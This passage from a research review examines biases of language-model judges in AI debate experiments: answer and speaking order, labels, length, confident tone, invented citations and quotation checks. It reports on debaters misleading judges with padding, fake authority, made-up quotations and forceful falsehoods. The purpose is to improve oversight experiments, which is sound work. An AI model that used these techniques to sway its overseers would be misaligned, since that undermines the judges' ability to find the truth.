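Soumik tested order bias by showing each judge two identical answers and allowing it to declare a tie. No judge's order score exceeded 0.04, and he called order bias negligible. But Zheng and colleagues had already found that their judges always called identical answers a tie, even though the same judges were often inconsistent when the answers were only similar. A low score on identical answers is therefore weak evidence that order bias is negligible in harder comparisons.

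Soumik's results on real pairs support this reading. He asked each judge for a verdict in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. For GPT-4o on MT-Bench, this raised the share of ties from 4% to 21%. Many of its verdicts must have changed with the order, although some changes may have been random.

### Assertive wording, false authority and self-critique

Debaters can also sound more certain than their evidence allows. Yin and colleagues tested how this affects model judges by having Llama 3.3 70B rewrite pairs of answers to factual questions so that the wrong answer used phrases such as "It is definitively established that" and the correct one used phrases such as "It is possible that". In another test, the wrong answer cited invented studies and institutions. Four more tests covered length, formatting, emotional tone and claims about majority opinion, and a seventh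 measured whether judgments stayed consistent when the order of the answers changed.

The study compared a plain prompt with two remedies. In the first, the judge was warned about the specific bias before reading the answers. In the second, self-critique, the judge gave a verdict, checked it for that bias and then decided again. Each cell below gives the judge's accuracy with the plain prompt, the warning and the self-critique, in that order.

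| Bias tested | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive wording | 99.0 / 99.0 / 99.4% | 92.4 / 96.0 / 96.2% | 92.8 / 96.4 / 96.2% |
| Invented authority | 78.8 / 90.6 / 84.4% | 71.2 / 82.8 / 82.4% | 51.0 / 74.8 / 65.6% |
| Length | 94.0 / 95.2 / 98.6% | 95.0 / 94.4 / 95.8% | 76.4 / 75.4 / 91.6% |
| Formatting | 97.6 / 96.8 / 98.4% | 95.2 / 94.6 / 97.2% | 91.2 / 90.8 / 95.6% |

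Assertive wording rarely misled Claude Opus 4.6, but invented authority often did. Self-critique improved results for 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. The exception was order consistency in gpt-oss-120b, which fell from 80.0% to 78.2%.

The advance warning worked better than self-critique against invented authority. Of 106 errors that Claude Opus 4.6 made with the plain prompt, the warning corrected 62 and self-critique corrected 28. In a typical failure of self-critique, the judge's critique identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still stated that bias had not affected the verdict.

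The design makes these gains hard to interpret. The assertive wording was always on the wrong answer, so a judge that always picked the more hesitant answer would score 100%. A warning that made the judge distrust confident writers would raise its score here, but would lower its accuracy in a debate where the honest side is confident for good reason. To rule out that the gains came from such distrust, the experiment would also need pairs in which the correct answer is the assertive one.

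The accuracy figures also combine the effects of bias and missing knowledge. A judge that cannot answer a factual question may choose wrongly even when both answers use neutral wording. The improvement between prompts is therefore more informative than the distance from 100%.

### Other prompts, and the problem with ties

Soumik compared nine ways of obtaining a verdict: a plain prompt, judging in both orders, a majority vote over three calls to one model, a panel of different models, a scoring rubric, step-by-step reasoning, a reference answer, and two combinations. The cheaper combination, which used the rubric and step-by-step reasoning in both orders, raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human labels on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%. It did not significantly improve agreement for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o.

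Human readers had labelled 24% of these pairs as ties, so recording a tie when the judge's verdicts differed between the two orders could match some of their labels. The same rule cut GPT-4o's agreement with the labels from 73.4% to 62.3% on LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. Debate questions resemble LLMBar because one answer is correct, so a tie is always wrong.

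Step-by-step reasoning worked better on LLMBar, where it raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement from 74% to 87%. It also reduced that judge's preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49. But it increased the preference for padded answers in four of the five judges, most in GPT-4o. Experimenters who add reasoning to correct one bias should therefore measure the others again.

The evidence on reasoning and order bias is mixed. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) measured how far a judge's assessment shifted when the order changed. Judges that answered without writing out their reasoning had fewer extreme shifts, even when their average shift was larger.

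Zarei and colleagues had the judge write an analysis of both summaries on criteria such as informativeness and fluency, then choose a winner or declare a tie on each criterion. This procedure reduced disagreement between the judge's verdicts in the two orders by 44% to 65%, compared with judging the same criteria without the analysis or the option of a tie.

Most of the agreement, however, consisted of ties. In both orders, the judges called the summaries equal in between half and two thirds of the comparisons and picked the same winner in only 9% to 29%. A debate judge has to choose a side, and when Zarei and colleagues removed the option of a tie, the procedure's verdicts flipped less often than a plain prompt's in only four of eight combinations of judge and layout.

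Adding only the option of a tie raised DeepSeek-V3.1's inconsistency from 53% to 70% when the article came first, even though the judge chose a tie in just one of 1,200 pairs. Small changes to a prompt's wording can thus change a judge's order bias, so an experimenter should measure the bias with the exact prompt that the debates will use.

### From two answers to a debate transcript

In all these tests, neither answer responds to the other. In a debate, however, a debater can tell the judge that its opponent has repeated one point three times or cited a study that does not exist. Such a reply might protect the judge from the bias, but it might also fail, or the opponent might make the same accusation falsely. Tests on independent answers can't show which of these happens.

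The judge's knowledge also differs between a quiz and a debate. Claude Opus 4.6 may resist a confident falsehood in a factual quiz because it already knows the answer. In a hidden-text debate, it cannot check most claims against the source, so a debater's tone may carry more weight. An accuracy of 99% in the quiz therefore does not guarantee similar resistance in the debate.

Debate experiments also select arguments for their effect on a judge. The model that wrote the padding in Soumik's pairs was not rewarded for winning. If the scoring model in best-of-N gives higher scores to longer or more confident arguments, the selected arguments will be longer or more confident than ordinary answers. A bias that rarely changes a verdict between ordinary answers could change more verdicts after this selection.

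Finally, a debate transcript has several rounds, and the same debater may write slightly more or come first in every round. These small advantages might add up, or the judge might stop responding to them after the first round. A test with one answer per side cannot distinguish these possibilities, but an experimenter can do so by padding one debater's speech in a single round and then in all of them.

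## Answer order and speaking order in debate experiments

Answer-order bias and speaking-order bias need different controls. Experimenters can reorder the judge's list of answers in any debate, but they can reorder the speeches only if neither debater replied to the other within the round.

In most debate experiments, the argument for the first-listed answer also comes first in the transcript. Khan and colleagues list the answers as A and B, and in every round they print Debater A's argument above Debater B's. In the debates of Kenton and colleagues, a debater called Alice always defends the first answer, and her text always comes before Bob's. If a judge favours Alice, the cause could be her answer's place in the list, her text's place in the transcript or her name.

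### What happened when Khan and colleagues swapped the sides

To swap a transcript, Khan and colleagues exchanged the two answers' labels, A and B, and reversed the order of the debaters' speeches in each round. The swapped transcript still makes sense because both debaters wrote simultaneously. Each debater also saw its own arguments first in the transcript, so neither wrote for a particular position.

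On 47 questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy changed more with the order than any other judge's, including GPT-4-Turbo's, in every protocol. Khan and colleagues suggest that weaker judges may guess because they cannot weigh the arguments properly.

Guessing doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because a judge can be confident in a verdict that depends on the order. Khan and colleagues measured GPT-4-Turbo's confidence using the probabilities it gave to the letters A and B. Its average confidence was lower on transcripts where the swap changed its verdict, but in a quarter of these cases it was still more than 98% confident. An experimenter who discarded only the low-confidence verdicts would therefore keep many that depend on the order.

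A confidence of 98% corresponds to log-odds of 3.9. If GPT-4-Turbo was that confident in both orders, its bias from answer order on those transcripts was at least 3.9, almost four times the b = 1 in the earlier worked example. The true bias was probably smaller, because GPT-4-Turbo was generally overconfident. Khan and colleagues expected better-calibrated probabilities from GPT-4-Base, which had not been trained to act as an assistant, but it picked answer A every time.

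They warn that a judge's accuracy may be artificially high if the order of the answers isn't swapped. Their single-order runs always listed the correct answer first, so a judge like GPT-4-Base, which favours the first answer, would score 100% in that order, 0% in the reverse order and 50% on average. A judge that favoured the second answer would score too low without the swap.

### Why using both orders did not change average accuracy

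Khan and colleagues recommend judging every debate in both orders. Kenton and colleagues consider randomising the order sufficient, because using both orders did not significantly change their mean accuracy and reduced the variance only slightly. These positions are compatible because both of Kenton and colleagues' designs already put the correct answer in each position about half the time. Khan and colleagues started from an order that always put it first, so adding the swapped order can change a biased judge's average accuracy a great deal.

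Khan and colleagues reused the transcript for the reverse order, while Kenton and colleagues had the debaters write a new debate. The second method can show whether average accuracy depends on using both orders, but not how often the order alone reverses a verdict.

Kenton and colleagues found order bias. They numbered the answers 1 and 2 and averaged the judge's choices, so 1.5 meant no overall preference. The averages often departed from 1.5, more so in debate than in the other protocols. Using both orders did not bring them closer to 1.5. The bias also persisted even though every judge prompt ended with an instruction that the order of the choices was random and should not influence the answer.

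The format may explain why the bias was stronger in debate. In direct answering, position bias can come only from the answer's place in the list. In debate, the answer's number, the debater's name and the speaking order always go together, so a slight bias towards each would add up to a larger one. Kenton and colleagues did not vary these features separately, so this explanation is a guess.

### Choosing between swapping and randomising

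Randomising the order is enough for estimating average accuracy on a large set of questions, but a small set can end up unbalanced by chance. With 128 questions, the number in each of Kenton and colleagues' tasks, coin tosses could easily put the correct answer first on anywhere from 41% to 59% of them. The judge from the earlier example, which scores 88% in one order and 50% in the other, would then score up to 3 points too high or too low. The experimenter can avoid this simply by putting the correct answer first on exactly half the questions. Keeping each question's order the same in every protocol also prevents any imbalance from favouring one protocol.

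Swapping is better when the experimenter wants to know about the judge or a particular debate. A judge can have an average position near 1.5 and still reverse many of its verdicts when the order changes, as GPT-5.4-mini did on MT-Bench. The experimenter can detect these reversals only by having the judge evaluate the same transcript again with the order swapped. The flip rates that Zarei and colleagues measured on news summaries suggest that recent judges still need this check.

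Judging a debate in both orders adds little computation when the debaters use best-of-N, although Kenton and colleagues object that it doubles the computation needed for judging. In Khan and colleagues' main experiment, three rounds with two debaters and 16 drafts per speech required at least 96 drafts for each debate, and a scoring model had to rate them, so one more verdict would add little. Writing a new debate for the reverse order takes far more computation than reusing the old one, and it measures order bias less precisely.

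For a large experiment, a reasonable compromise is to balance the order across all the questions and judge a random sample of the transcripts in both orders. The experimenter can measure accuracy on the full set and the flip rate on the sample. If the flip rate is high, they can run the second judgement on the remaining transcripts.

### Separating the list, the labels and the last speech

Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, tested some of these features separately. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 evaluate debates that people had written on debate.org. In each debate, Pro supports a proposition, Con opposes it, and the audience's votes determine the winner. The debates had three to five rounds and averaged about 1,600 words.

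The bias tests used a selection of 1,300 debates in which Pro and Con each opened half the time. The opening side won half the debates, so the side that spoke last also won half.

The prompt ended by asking the judge to name the winner, and this instruction listed the two sides in a certain order. Liu, Liu and He changed that order without moving any speeches. They also changed which label stood for which side. The table shows how many verdicts changed to Con and how many to Pro after each edit. If an edit had no systematic effect, the two numbers would be about equal.

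| Change to the prompt | GPT-3.5: to Con / to Pro | GPT-4: to Con / to Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Con always second in the instruction, instead of in a random place | 86 / 25 | 54 / 6 |
| Con labelled B instead of A | 178 / 59 | 36 / 4 |
| Con labelled −1 instead of 1 | 556 / 33 | 166 / 11 |

Both models favoured the side that the instruction mentioned second, and both favoured the labels B and −1. The labels −1 and 1 had the largest effect, perhaps because the judge's preference for a label was unrelated to the debate. The letters M and N produced very little bias in GPT-3.5, so neutral labels can help. Khan and colleagues' swap also gives each side each letter once, which cancels a preference for B in the average.

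Asking for an explanation first did not clearly remove the bias. In a pilot test, Liu, Liu and He found that GPT-3.5's verdicts shifted further towards Pro when it evaluated both sides before naming a winner than when they simply randomised the order. They suspect that the explanation introduced an opposite bias, which partly hid the original one.

To test speaking order, Liu, Liu and He kept Pro first in the instruction and compared debates that Pro ended with debates that Con ended. Their counts imply that GPT-3.5 picked the last speaker in 63% to 67% of its verdicts, depending on the labels, and GPT-4 did so in 53% to 55%. The audience picked the last speaker in exactly 50% of the same debates.

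These figures may understate the models' preference. If the human voters also favoured the last speaker, the last speakers in this sample won half the votes with weaker arguments, and an unbiased judge would have picked them less than half the time. But the debates that Pro ended were not the same ones that Con ended, so differences in content could explain part of the result. Liu, Liu and He found that GPT-4 was biased in the same direction on 52 transcripts from a second collection of debates.

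A bias towards the last speaker can look like skill when the sample is unbalanced. On debate.org, Con spoke last in about 78% of debates and won more than half of them. Always picking the last speaker matches the audience's verdict 67.5% of the time. A judge that favours the last speaker will therefore agree with the audience more often than its understanding of the arguments would justify.

### The second debater's advantage in sequential debates

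The debaters on debate.org took turns, so the last speaker could answer everything the other side had written. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found a similar advantage when the debaters were language models. The experiment included both sequential and simultaneous debates on 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, such as whether to report a student who cheats. The debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku. None of the questions has a correct answer, so the experiment measures win rates but not judge accuracy.

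Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates, with each model opening half of them. If speaking order made no difference, the second debater would win about 145. Winning 163, or 56%, would be significantly above chance in a two-sided test at the 5% level. The second debater won more than half the debates in all six pairings, and its wins were far above chance in five of them. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was also the most uneven pairing. Overall, o3 won 76% of those debates, so speaking order could decide fewer of them.

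The format also affected the ratings. In simultaneous debates, GPT-4o had an Elo rating of −35 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had −88. In sequential debates, GPT-4o fell to −60 and Gemini rose to −54, which put Gemini slightly ahead. The other two models kept their ranks and changed by less than 10 points.

However, the experiment did not fully separate speaking second from having the easier side to defend. The model that spoke first in a sequential debate also chose which stance to argue, and its opponent got the other one. Before choosing, the first speaker read a description of the judge that Carro and colleagues had written to conflict with the model's earlier opinion. First speakers often abandoned that opinion to suit this imaginary judge, but the real judge had no such personality and was told to be objective.

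The second debater may therefore often have received the stance that the models originally preferred. The judge may have preferred that stance too, since it picked the same stance in an average of 86% of the sequential debates on a given question, regardless of who was arguing. Having each model open once does not solve the problem, because if both models choose the same stance when they open, that stance comes first in both debates.

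Carro and colleagues could check this with their existing data by counting only the questions on which the two models chose opposite stances, because on those questions each stance came first once and second once. Until someone does this, their result is evidence that the second debater in this setup had an advantage, but not that speaking second caused all of it.

### Why the advantage may not show up in accuracy

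Kenton and colleagues also compared sequential and simultaneous debates. They noted that Bob might benefit from speaking last in sequential debates, but they found no significant difference in judge accuracy and concluded that the asymmetry was unimportant. Their accuracy figures do not support so broad a conclusion, because Bob could win many more debates without accuracy changing much.

For example, suppose that in the log-odds model the evidence favours the correct answer by d = 1 and speaking last adds 0.5 in that speaker's favour.

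| | Judge accuracy | Share of debates the last speaker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Correct debater speaks last | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| Wrong debater speaks last | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| Average, with each case half the time | 72.0% | 59.8% |
| No speaking-order effect | 73.1% | 50.0% |

The last speaker wins almost 60% of the debates, but average accuracy is only about 1 point lower than it would be if speaking last gave no advantage. Chance variation could easily hide a difference that small. Kenton and colleagues' five tasks without hidden text or images had 640 questions in total. With one verdict per question, an accuracy of 72% would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way.

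The comparison also cannot detect a judge's bias towards the text it read most recently. Bob's text comes after Alice's in both formats, so this bias would help him equally in simultaneous and sequential debates. The comparison can detect only the additional effect of letting Bob see and answer Alice's latest speech.

To look for that effect, an experimenter should compare both Bob's win rate and judge accuracy between the two formats. In cross-play, each model should play Bob equally often. Otherwise, the model that usually speaks last could gain rating points unrelated to its skill.

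### Why a sequential transcript cannot be swapped

In a sequential debate, the second speaker's text depends on the first speaker's text in the same round. Suppose Alice argues that a tenant gave proper notice because the tenant posted a letter on 3 May, and Bob replies that the letter is postmarked June. If an experimenter prints Bob's speech first, he is objecting to a letter that nobody has mentioned. This order might confuse the judge, and a change in its verdict could come from that confusion.

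Carro and colleagues instead reran each debate with the other model opening, which they call a pseudo-swap. This balances how often each model speaks second, but it produces new arguments. For example, Alice may never mention the letter when she speaks second if Bob has already pointed out the June postmark. The two verdicts apply to different debates, so they can't be used to calculate a flip rate for one transcript.

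Speaking order can affect the content of a discussion even when there is no separate judge. *When Order Matters* (2026) studied groups of models that speak in turn and decide by majority vote. When a strong model spoke before two weaker ones rather than after them, it had more influence and the group's final answers were more accurate. The first speech could shape what the later speakers wrote and how they voted. In a debate with fixed sides, the first speaker loses part of this advantage because the opponent cannot change its answer.

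### Is the last word a bias or a better argument?

In a sequential debate, the second speaker can answer one more of its opponent's speeches than the first speaker can (three rather than two in a three-round debate). The judge has good reason to move towards the second speaker if its last speech exposes a false claim, but no new reason if that speech only repeats its opening. Either speech could raise the second speaker's win rate by the same amount.

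An experimenter can separate the effect of a speech's position in the transcript from the advantage of replying by using simultaneous debates, in which both sides answer the same number of speeches. Showing the judge the same transcript in both orders measures how much it favours whichever speech comes last. If the second speaker has a larger advantage than this in sequential debates, the difference probably comes from the chance to reply. Khan and colleagues' swap is similar to showing the transcript in both orders, but it also changes the order of the answers. Moving only the speeches, with the list of answers and the labels fixed, would isolate the effect of the speeches' position.

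Questions with known answers can also help test whether the last speaker's advantage comes from recency or from the chance to rebut. A preference for the most recent speech should help a correct debater and a wrong one equally on the log-odds scale. A chance to rebut should help the correct debater more, if Irving and colleagues are right that lies are easier to refute than to defend. The experimenter can use simultaneous debates as a baseline and compare how much accuracy rises when the correct debater speaks last with how much it falls when the wrong one does. Carro and colleagues could not run this test because their questions have no correct answers.

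Some results suggest that model judges gain little from rebuttals. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between one-round and three-round debates. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 became less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed high without improving. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debates on code and logic problems between a model that proposes an answer and one that criticises it. Removing the rebuttal rounds did not measurably change the judge's performance, and a single independent critique provided most of the benefit.

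If judges learn so little from rebuttals, a last-speaker advantage seems more likely to be a bias than a real advantage in argument. But these experiments don't rule out a real advantage, because they removed speeches from both sides at once. Two opposing rebuttals might each persuade the judge and cancel out, leaving accuracy unchanged, while one extra rebuttal from Bob would still win him votes.

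The direction of the speaking-order bias can also vary with the judge and the material. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that human judges of sequential debates favoured the first speaker, although they used only four stories. Experimenters cannot correct for speaking order by assuming the last speaker always gains.

The easiest precaution is simultaneous turns. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites Carro and colleagues' result as its reason for avoiding sequential debate, and also swaps the order of the arguments. The swap is still necessary because the judge has to read one side last. In studies of sequential debate itself, each side should speak last equally often, and the experimenter should report accuracy separately for the two cases.

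## Longer and more confident arguments in debate experiments

Swapping the order of the two sides balances any effect of answer order but does not change the length of their speeches, so experimenters have to limit length while the debaters are writing or correct for it afterwards. Tone is harder to control than length because a program can count words but has no simple way to measure how forceful they sound.

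### The length tournament

Khan and colleagues created six players by asking both Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words. The players debated 291 QuALITY questions in a Swiss tournament, which pairs players with similar records, and GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates. Elo ratings rose with the number of words requested.

The tournament shows that a model could raise its rating just by writing more. It does not by itself prove Khan and colleagues' conclusion that the judge favoured longer arguments even when they were worse. They told debaters in the prompt that a short paragraph and one quotation take about 100 words, so a 300-word speech has room for about three quotations. A judge that cannot see the story has good reason to prefer three relevant quotations to one.

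The length of arguments nearly misled Khan and colleagues about critique-and-refinement, a method for improving a debater's drafts. A critic model that can read the story writes several critiques of a draft, a scoring model picks the most helpful one, and the debater rewrites the draft. In early trials the rewritten arguments won more often, but they were also much longer, and the researchers could not tell whether the arguments were any better. When the critic made five suggestions, the debaters adopted all of them and ignored the word limit, so the researchers allowed only two.

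Under the final word limits, adding critiques gave the strongest model little advantage. GPT-4-Turbo with 16 critiques per argument beat GPT-4-Turbo without critiques in 50.4% of the verdicts from a GPT-4-Turbo judge, 50.6% from Claude 2.1 and 54.1% from GPT-3.5. Chance could easily produce the first two results. Best-of-4 sampling beat the 16 critiques with all three judges, winning between 53% and 57% of verdicts. These results don't show how much of the earlier advantage came from length, but an experimenter who trusted the earlier win rates could have chosen the weaker method.

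### How Khan and colleagues enforced a word limit

Asking for a word count was not enough. Claude 2.1 sometimes wrote 70 words more than the prompt requested, while GPT-4-Turbo kept closer to the target. Khan and colleagues looked at how far each model strayed and then built a filter:

1. The prompt asks the debater for 100 words.
2. The debater writes three drafts for every one needed, which makes 48 drafts for a best-of-16 speech.
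3. A program rejects drafts outside the range of 70 to 150 words.
4. If fewer than 16 drafts remain, the program refills the set from the rejected ones and cuts any that are too long. It closes a quotation that the cut interrupts, so that the quotation checker can still verify the fragment, and marks the argument as truncated.
5. The scoring model picks the most persuasive of the 16.

Rejecting drafts before scoring them prevents the scoring model from picking a 250-word draft because of a point near its end that the program would then cut off.

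The fallback in step 4 shortens long drafts but cannot lengthen short ones, so an argument of 60 words could still reach the judge. A truncated argument also ends abruptly and carries a visible mark, which might influence the verdict. The spare drafts should keep such cases rare, but models that are bad at following word counts will produce the most of them.

Later experiments have often used a simpler control. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debaters were prompted to write at most 100 words per turn, mainly to keep human readers' attention.

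### Equal transcripts or equal speeches

Consultancy has one speaker and debate has two, so an experimenter cannot match both speech length and transcript length across the two protocols. Khan and colleagues matched transcript length by giving consultants a target of 200 words and a limit of 300, twice the debaters' figures. They did this to rule out the possibility that debate did better only because the judge had more to read. Kenton and colleagues matched speech length instead, asking both consultants and debaters for at most 150 words per turn.

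| Maximum words over three rounds | Khan and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Both debaters together | 900 | 900 |
| Each debater | 450 | 450 |
| The consultant | 900 | 450 |

Both designs could favour debate, for different reasons. In Khan and colleagues' design, a consultant defending the wrong answer gets twice as many words as a debater defending it, and no opponent replies. In Kenton and colleagues' design, the judge in a consultancy sees only about half as much argument as the judge in a debate.

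Other results suggest that the extra text does not explain debate's lead in the second study. Kenton and colleagues cut both protocols from three rounds to one and found no significant change in accuracy. A one-round debate contains at most 300 words of argument, fewer than the 450 in a three-round consultancy.

The evidence on whether longer consultancies mislead the judge is less direct. Khan and colleagues found that model judges became more accurate as consultancies went on, and that consultants on both sides became less persuasive. They suggest that the judge deferred less to the consultant as it asked more questions. Longer speeches don't let the judge ask more questions, so they might have a different effect. Running the same consultancies with limits of 150 and 300 words would test this.

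### What a word limit leaves in place

With a range of 70 to 150 words, one debater can still write more than twice as much as the other. In the log-odds model used earlier, with its invented verbosity bias of c = 1, a 150-word argument would gain 132 Elo points against a 70-word one. A 300-word argument would gain 191 points against a 100-word one, so the filter removes less than a third of that advantage when the two arguments are at opposite ends of the range.

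The actual differences in length were probably much smaller, since GPT-4-Turbo stayed near 100 words. But other models varied more, and arguments improved by critique-and-refinement still tended to be longer. The remaining differences therefore correlated with the debater's model and method, and may confound the cross-play ratings.

Two 100-word arguments can also contain very different amounts of evidence. Khan and colleagues found that the stronger debaters within each model family used more verified quotations. Claude models quoted most often but used shorter quotations. Weaker debaters more often repeated or made up quotations. Best-of-N and critique-and-refinement increased the number of verified quotations.

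Some of the resulting gain in ratings is probably deserved, because these debaters gave the judge more evidence. But verification shows only that the quoted words appear in the story, and a real quotation can be irrelevant or misleading. An experimenter could test whether a judge merely counts quotations by adding verified but irrelevant ones to one side's argument and checking whether that side wins more often.

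A word limit also does nothing about headings, bullet points and bold text, so experimenters should remove these as well.

### Quotations without arguments

Khan and colleagues also tested speeches containing only quotations, only arguments, or both, with GPT-4-Turbo as debater, consultant and judge. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone, because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was much more accurate with quotations alone than with both. They still used both in their main experiments, because that format is easier for people to read and closer to how people use language models.

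Kenton and colleagues take this as a sign that the quotation checker, rather than the argument, accounts for most of the judge's accuracy on QuALITY. They doubt that people supervising much more capable systems would have such a tool. The theory behind debate is that lies are easier to refute than to defend, so letting both sides argue should help the honest one, but here it helped the dishonest one more.

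There are at least two possible explanations for the result. The prose may have misled the judge through its tone or its false claims. Or debaters who wrote no prose may have used the space for more quotations, which gave the judge more evidence. An experimenter could test which is right by taking finished debates that contain both prose and quotations and deleting the prose. The evidence would stay the same, so any gain in accuracy would have to come from removing the prose.

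Judges also sometimes believed quotations that the checker had marked as unverified. Khan and colleagues tested this on 150 questions by changing the marks on one side's quotations from verified to unverified without changing the words. With their first prompt, accuracy stayed about the same whichever side they changed, so the judge was ignoring the marks. They then explained the marks more explicitly and told the judge to consider them when reasoning about its verdict. With this new prompt, accuracy was high when the wrong side's quotations were marked unverified and low when the correct side's were.

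The revised judge followed the marks even when they were false. This is the right behaviour if the checker is reliable, but a correct debater who misquotes a word or two will lose credit for a passage that really is in the story.

### Why the judge's confidence is a poor safeguard

GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident as a judge in every form of debate and consultancy that Khan and colleagues tested. This suggests that discarding a judge's uncertain verdicts would be a poor way to filter out errors caused by a misleading style.

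Khan and colleagues also measured accuracy using only verdicts above a given confidence. Debate was more accurate than consultancy at every threshold. In consultancy, where overconfidence was worst, even the most confident verdicts were not especially accurate. The judge was better calibrated in interactive debates, where a person had questioned the debaters, but they think this was probably because the judge could read the person's questions.

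The same model scored the drafts for best-of-N. It compared each draft with a placeholder for the opponent's speech, an eleven-word sentence asserting that the opponent's answer was the best choice. In one printed example, it gave one draft a 99.98% chance of winning and another 95.4%, so the choice depended on a small difference between two inflated numbers. Every draft was also many times longer than the placeholder, so the scores may not predict well how a draft would do against a real opponent. Kenton and colleagues avoided the placeholder by having the model compare the drafts with one another.

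### Forceful falsehoods against neutral truths

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested confident wording in a one-turn debate with no rebuttal, using questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. One debater explained the correct answer neutrally, and the other defended a false answer in forceful, emotional language without admitting any doubt. For example, when asked whether sharks can get cancer, the first said they can, while the second insisted that sharks' unique immune system prevents it.

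Agarwal and Khanna tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using the same model for both debaters and the judge in each debate. They randomised the answer order and repeated the experiment with ten word limits, from 30 to 300. The judge chose an answer and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Agarwal and Khanna divided this rating by 5 and multiplied the result by the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer. For example, a rating of 4 with a probability of 0.92 became 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.

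Their main measure, the confidence-weighted persuasion override rate, is

total confidence in wrong verdicts / total confidence in all verdicts.

For most of the models, this rate was lowest with a limit of 90 to 120 words. Above that range, Mistral 7B's rate rose again, Phi-4 14B's stayed fairly low, and the Llama and Granite models' rates had risen again by 300 words. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short answers contain too little detail to identify the truth, and that very long ones allow more rhetoric.

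However, the measure combines how often a judge is wrong with how confident it is. A judge that is wrong on 30 of 100 questions, with a confidence of 0.8 when right and 0.5 when wrong, has a weighted error rate of 15 / (15 + 56), or 21%. If its confidence when wrong falls to 0.3, the rate drops to 14%, although it still makes 30 mistakes. This may have happened at the longer limits, because the Llama model and Qwen 14B became less confident in their wrong verdicts as the limit rose, but Phi-4 14B often stated high confidence even when it was wrong.

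The experiment also doesn't directly test verbosity bias, because both sides had the same length limit. However, the prompt asked the neutral debater to be concise, so the false argument may have been longer when the limit was high. Another possibility is that longer arguments are harder to assess, which is consistent with the results of *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025). That study compared models' rankings of arguments from real debates with those of a formal method based on which arguments support or attack each other. With a plain prompt, the models did best on the shortest quarter of the arguments. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect of length.

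A more serious problem is that only the false answer was argued forcefully. A small judge model with the misconception about sharks might choose the false answer even if both sides wrote neutrally. The errors therefore combine the effect of the forceful style with that of the judge's misconceptions. Separating the two effects requires four versions of each debate, one for each combination of neutral and forceful sides.

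Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues came closer to this design. They took an ordinary debate about a detective story and rewrote either the correct side or the wrong side to be wordier, fuller of jargon, or otherwise manipulative. Their main judges were people, and six language models only screened the debates. A rewritten debate stayed in the study if it moved at least one model towards the rewritten side and none away from it. Because of this selection, the study cannot show how often such styles sway model judges. The wordier versions also contained an extra supporting reason, which the opponent's unchanged speeches did not answer.

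Agarwal and Khanna's results may also exaggerate the danger for larger judges. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tested how six models respond to persuasion and found that the smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, was extremely compliant. But size does not guarantee resistance. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan and colleagues (2025) subjected GPT-4o to sustained misleading persuasion on MMLU-Pro, a hard general-knowledge test, and it answered only 27% of questions correctly. That setting resembles consultancy more than debate, because no opposing debater contradicted the false claims.

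### When length or confidence is a fair signal

The advocate of a true answer may have more to say because there is more evidence for it. A judge should dismiss padding, but it should still notice the additional evidence. Soumik found that model judges can do the latter outside debate, since all five of his judges usually preferred a complete answer to a truncated one.

How much weight a judge should give to length depends on how often the longer speech is the correct one. Suppose the correct debater writes the longer speech in 60% of debates. A judge with no other information should then give the longer side a 60% chance of being right, which shifts the log-odds by 0.41 in that side's favor. A judge that shifts them by 1 gives length more than twice the weight it should. If the judge has already taken account of the extra evidence in the longer speech, even 0.41 is too much, because the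 judge would be counting that evidence twice.

On QuALITY, the length of an argument is probably a weak signal of which side is right. Khan and colleagues chose the dataset partly because its long stories give both sides plenty to quote, and they used the most plausible wrong answers. The signal may be stronger in a dispute over a short contract, where the wrong side could run out of relevant clauses. It also weakens once debaters learn that longer arguments win, because both sides can pad their arguments.

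A debater's confidence is also a poor guide to whether its answer is right. Khan and colleagues told both debaters to be assertive, whichever answer they had to defend, so an assertive tone reflects the prompt more than the evidence. The title of *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) points to a further difficulty. If both debaters expect to win, the judge cannot tell from their stated confidence which of them is right.

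Hesitation can help a judge identify the wrong answer, partly because models trained to be honest often concede when they defend a falsehood. Khan and colleagues found that the debater with the wrong answer was also more likely to mention the critique it had received, so they rejected any draft containing the word "critique". A judge that notices such slips will be accurate with these debaters but could fail with one that lies fluently.

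To measure how much a judge responds to length itself, an experimenter can take finished debates and pad one side's speeches without adding any claim or quotation, first for the correct side and then for the wrong one. If the judge is right 80% of the time when the correct side is padded and 65% when the wrong side is padded, the log-odds of a correct verdict are 1.39 and 0.62. Half the difference, 0.38, is the average shift in log-odds toward the padded side. The experimenter can test confidence the same way by rewriting the tone of one side's speeches and leaving the claims and quotations unchanged.

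## Arguments written by the judge's own model family

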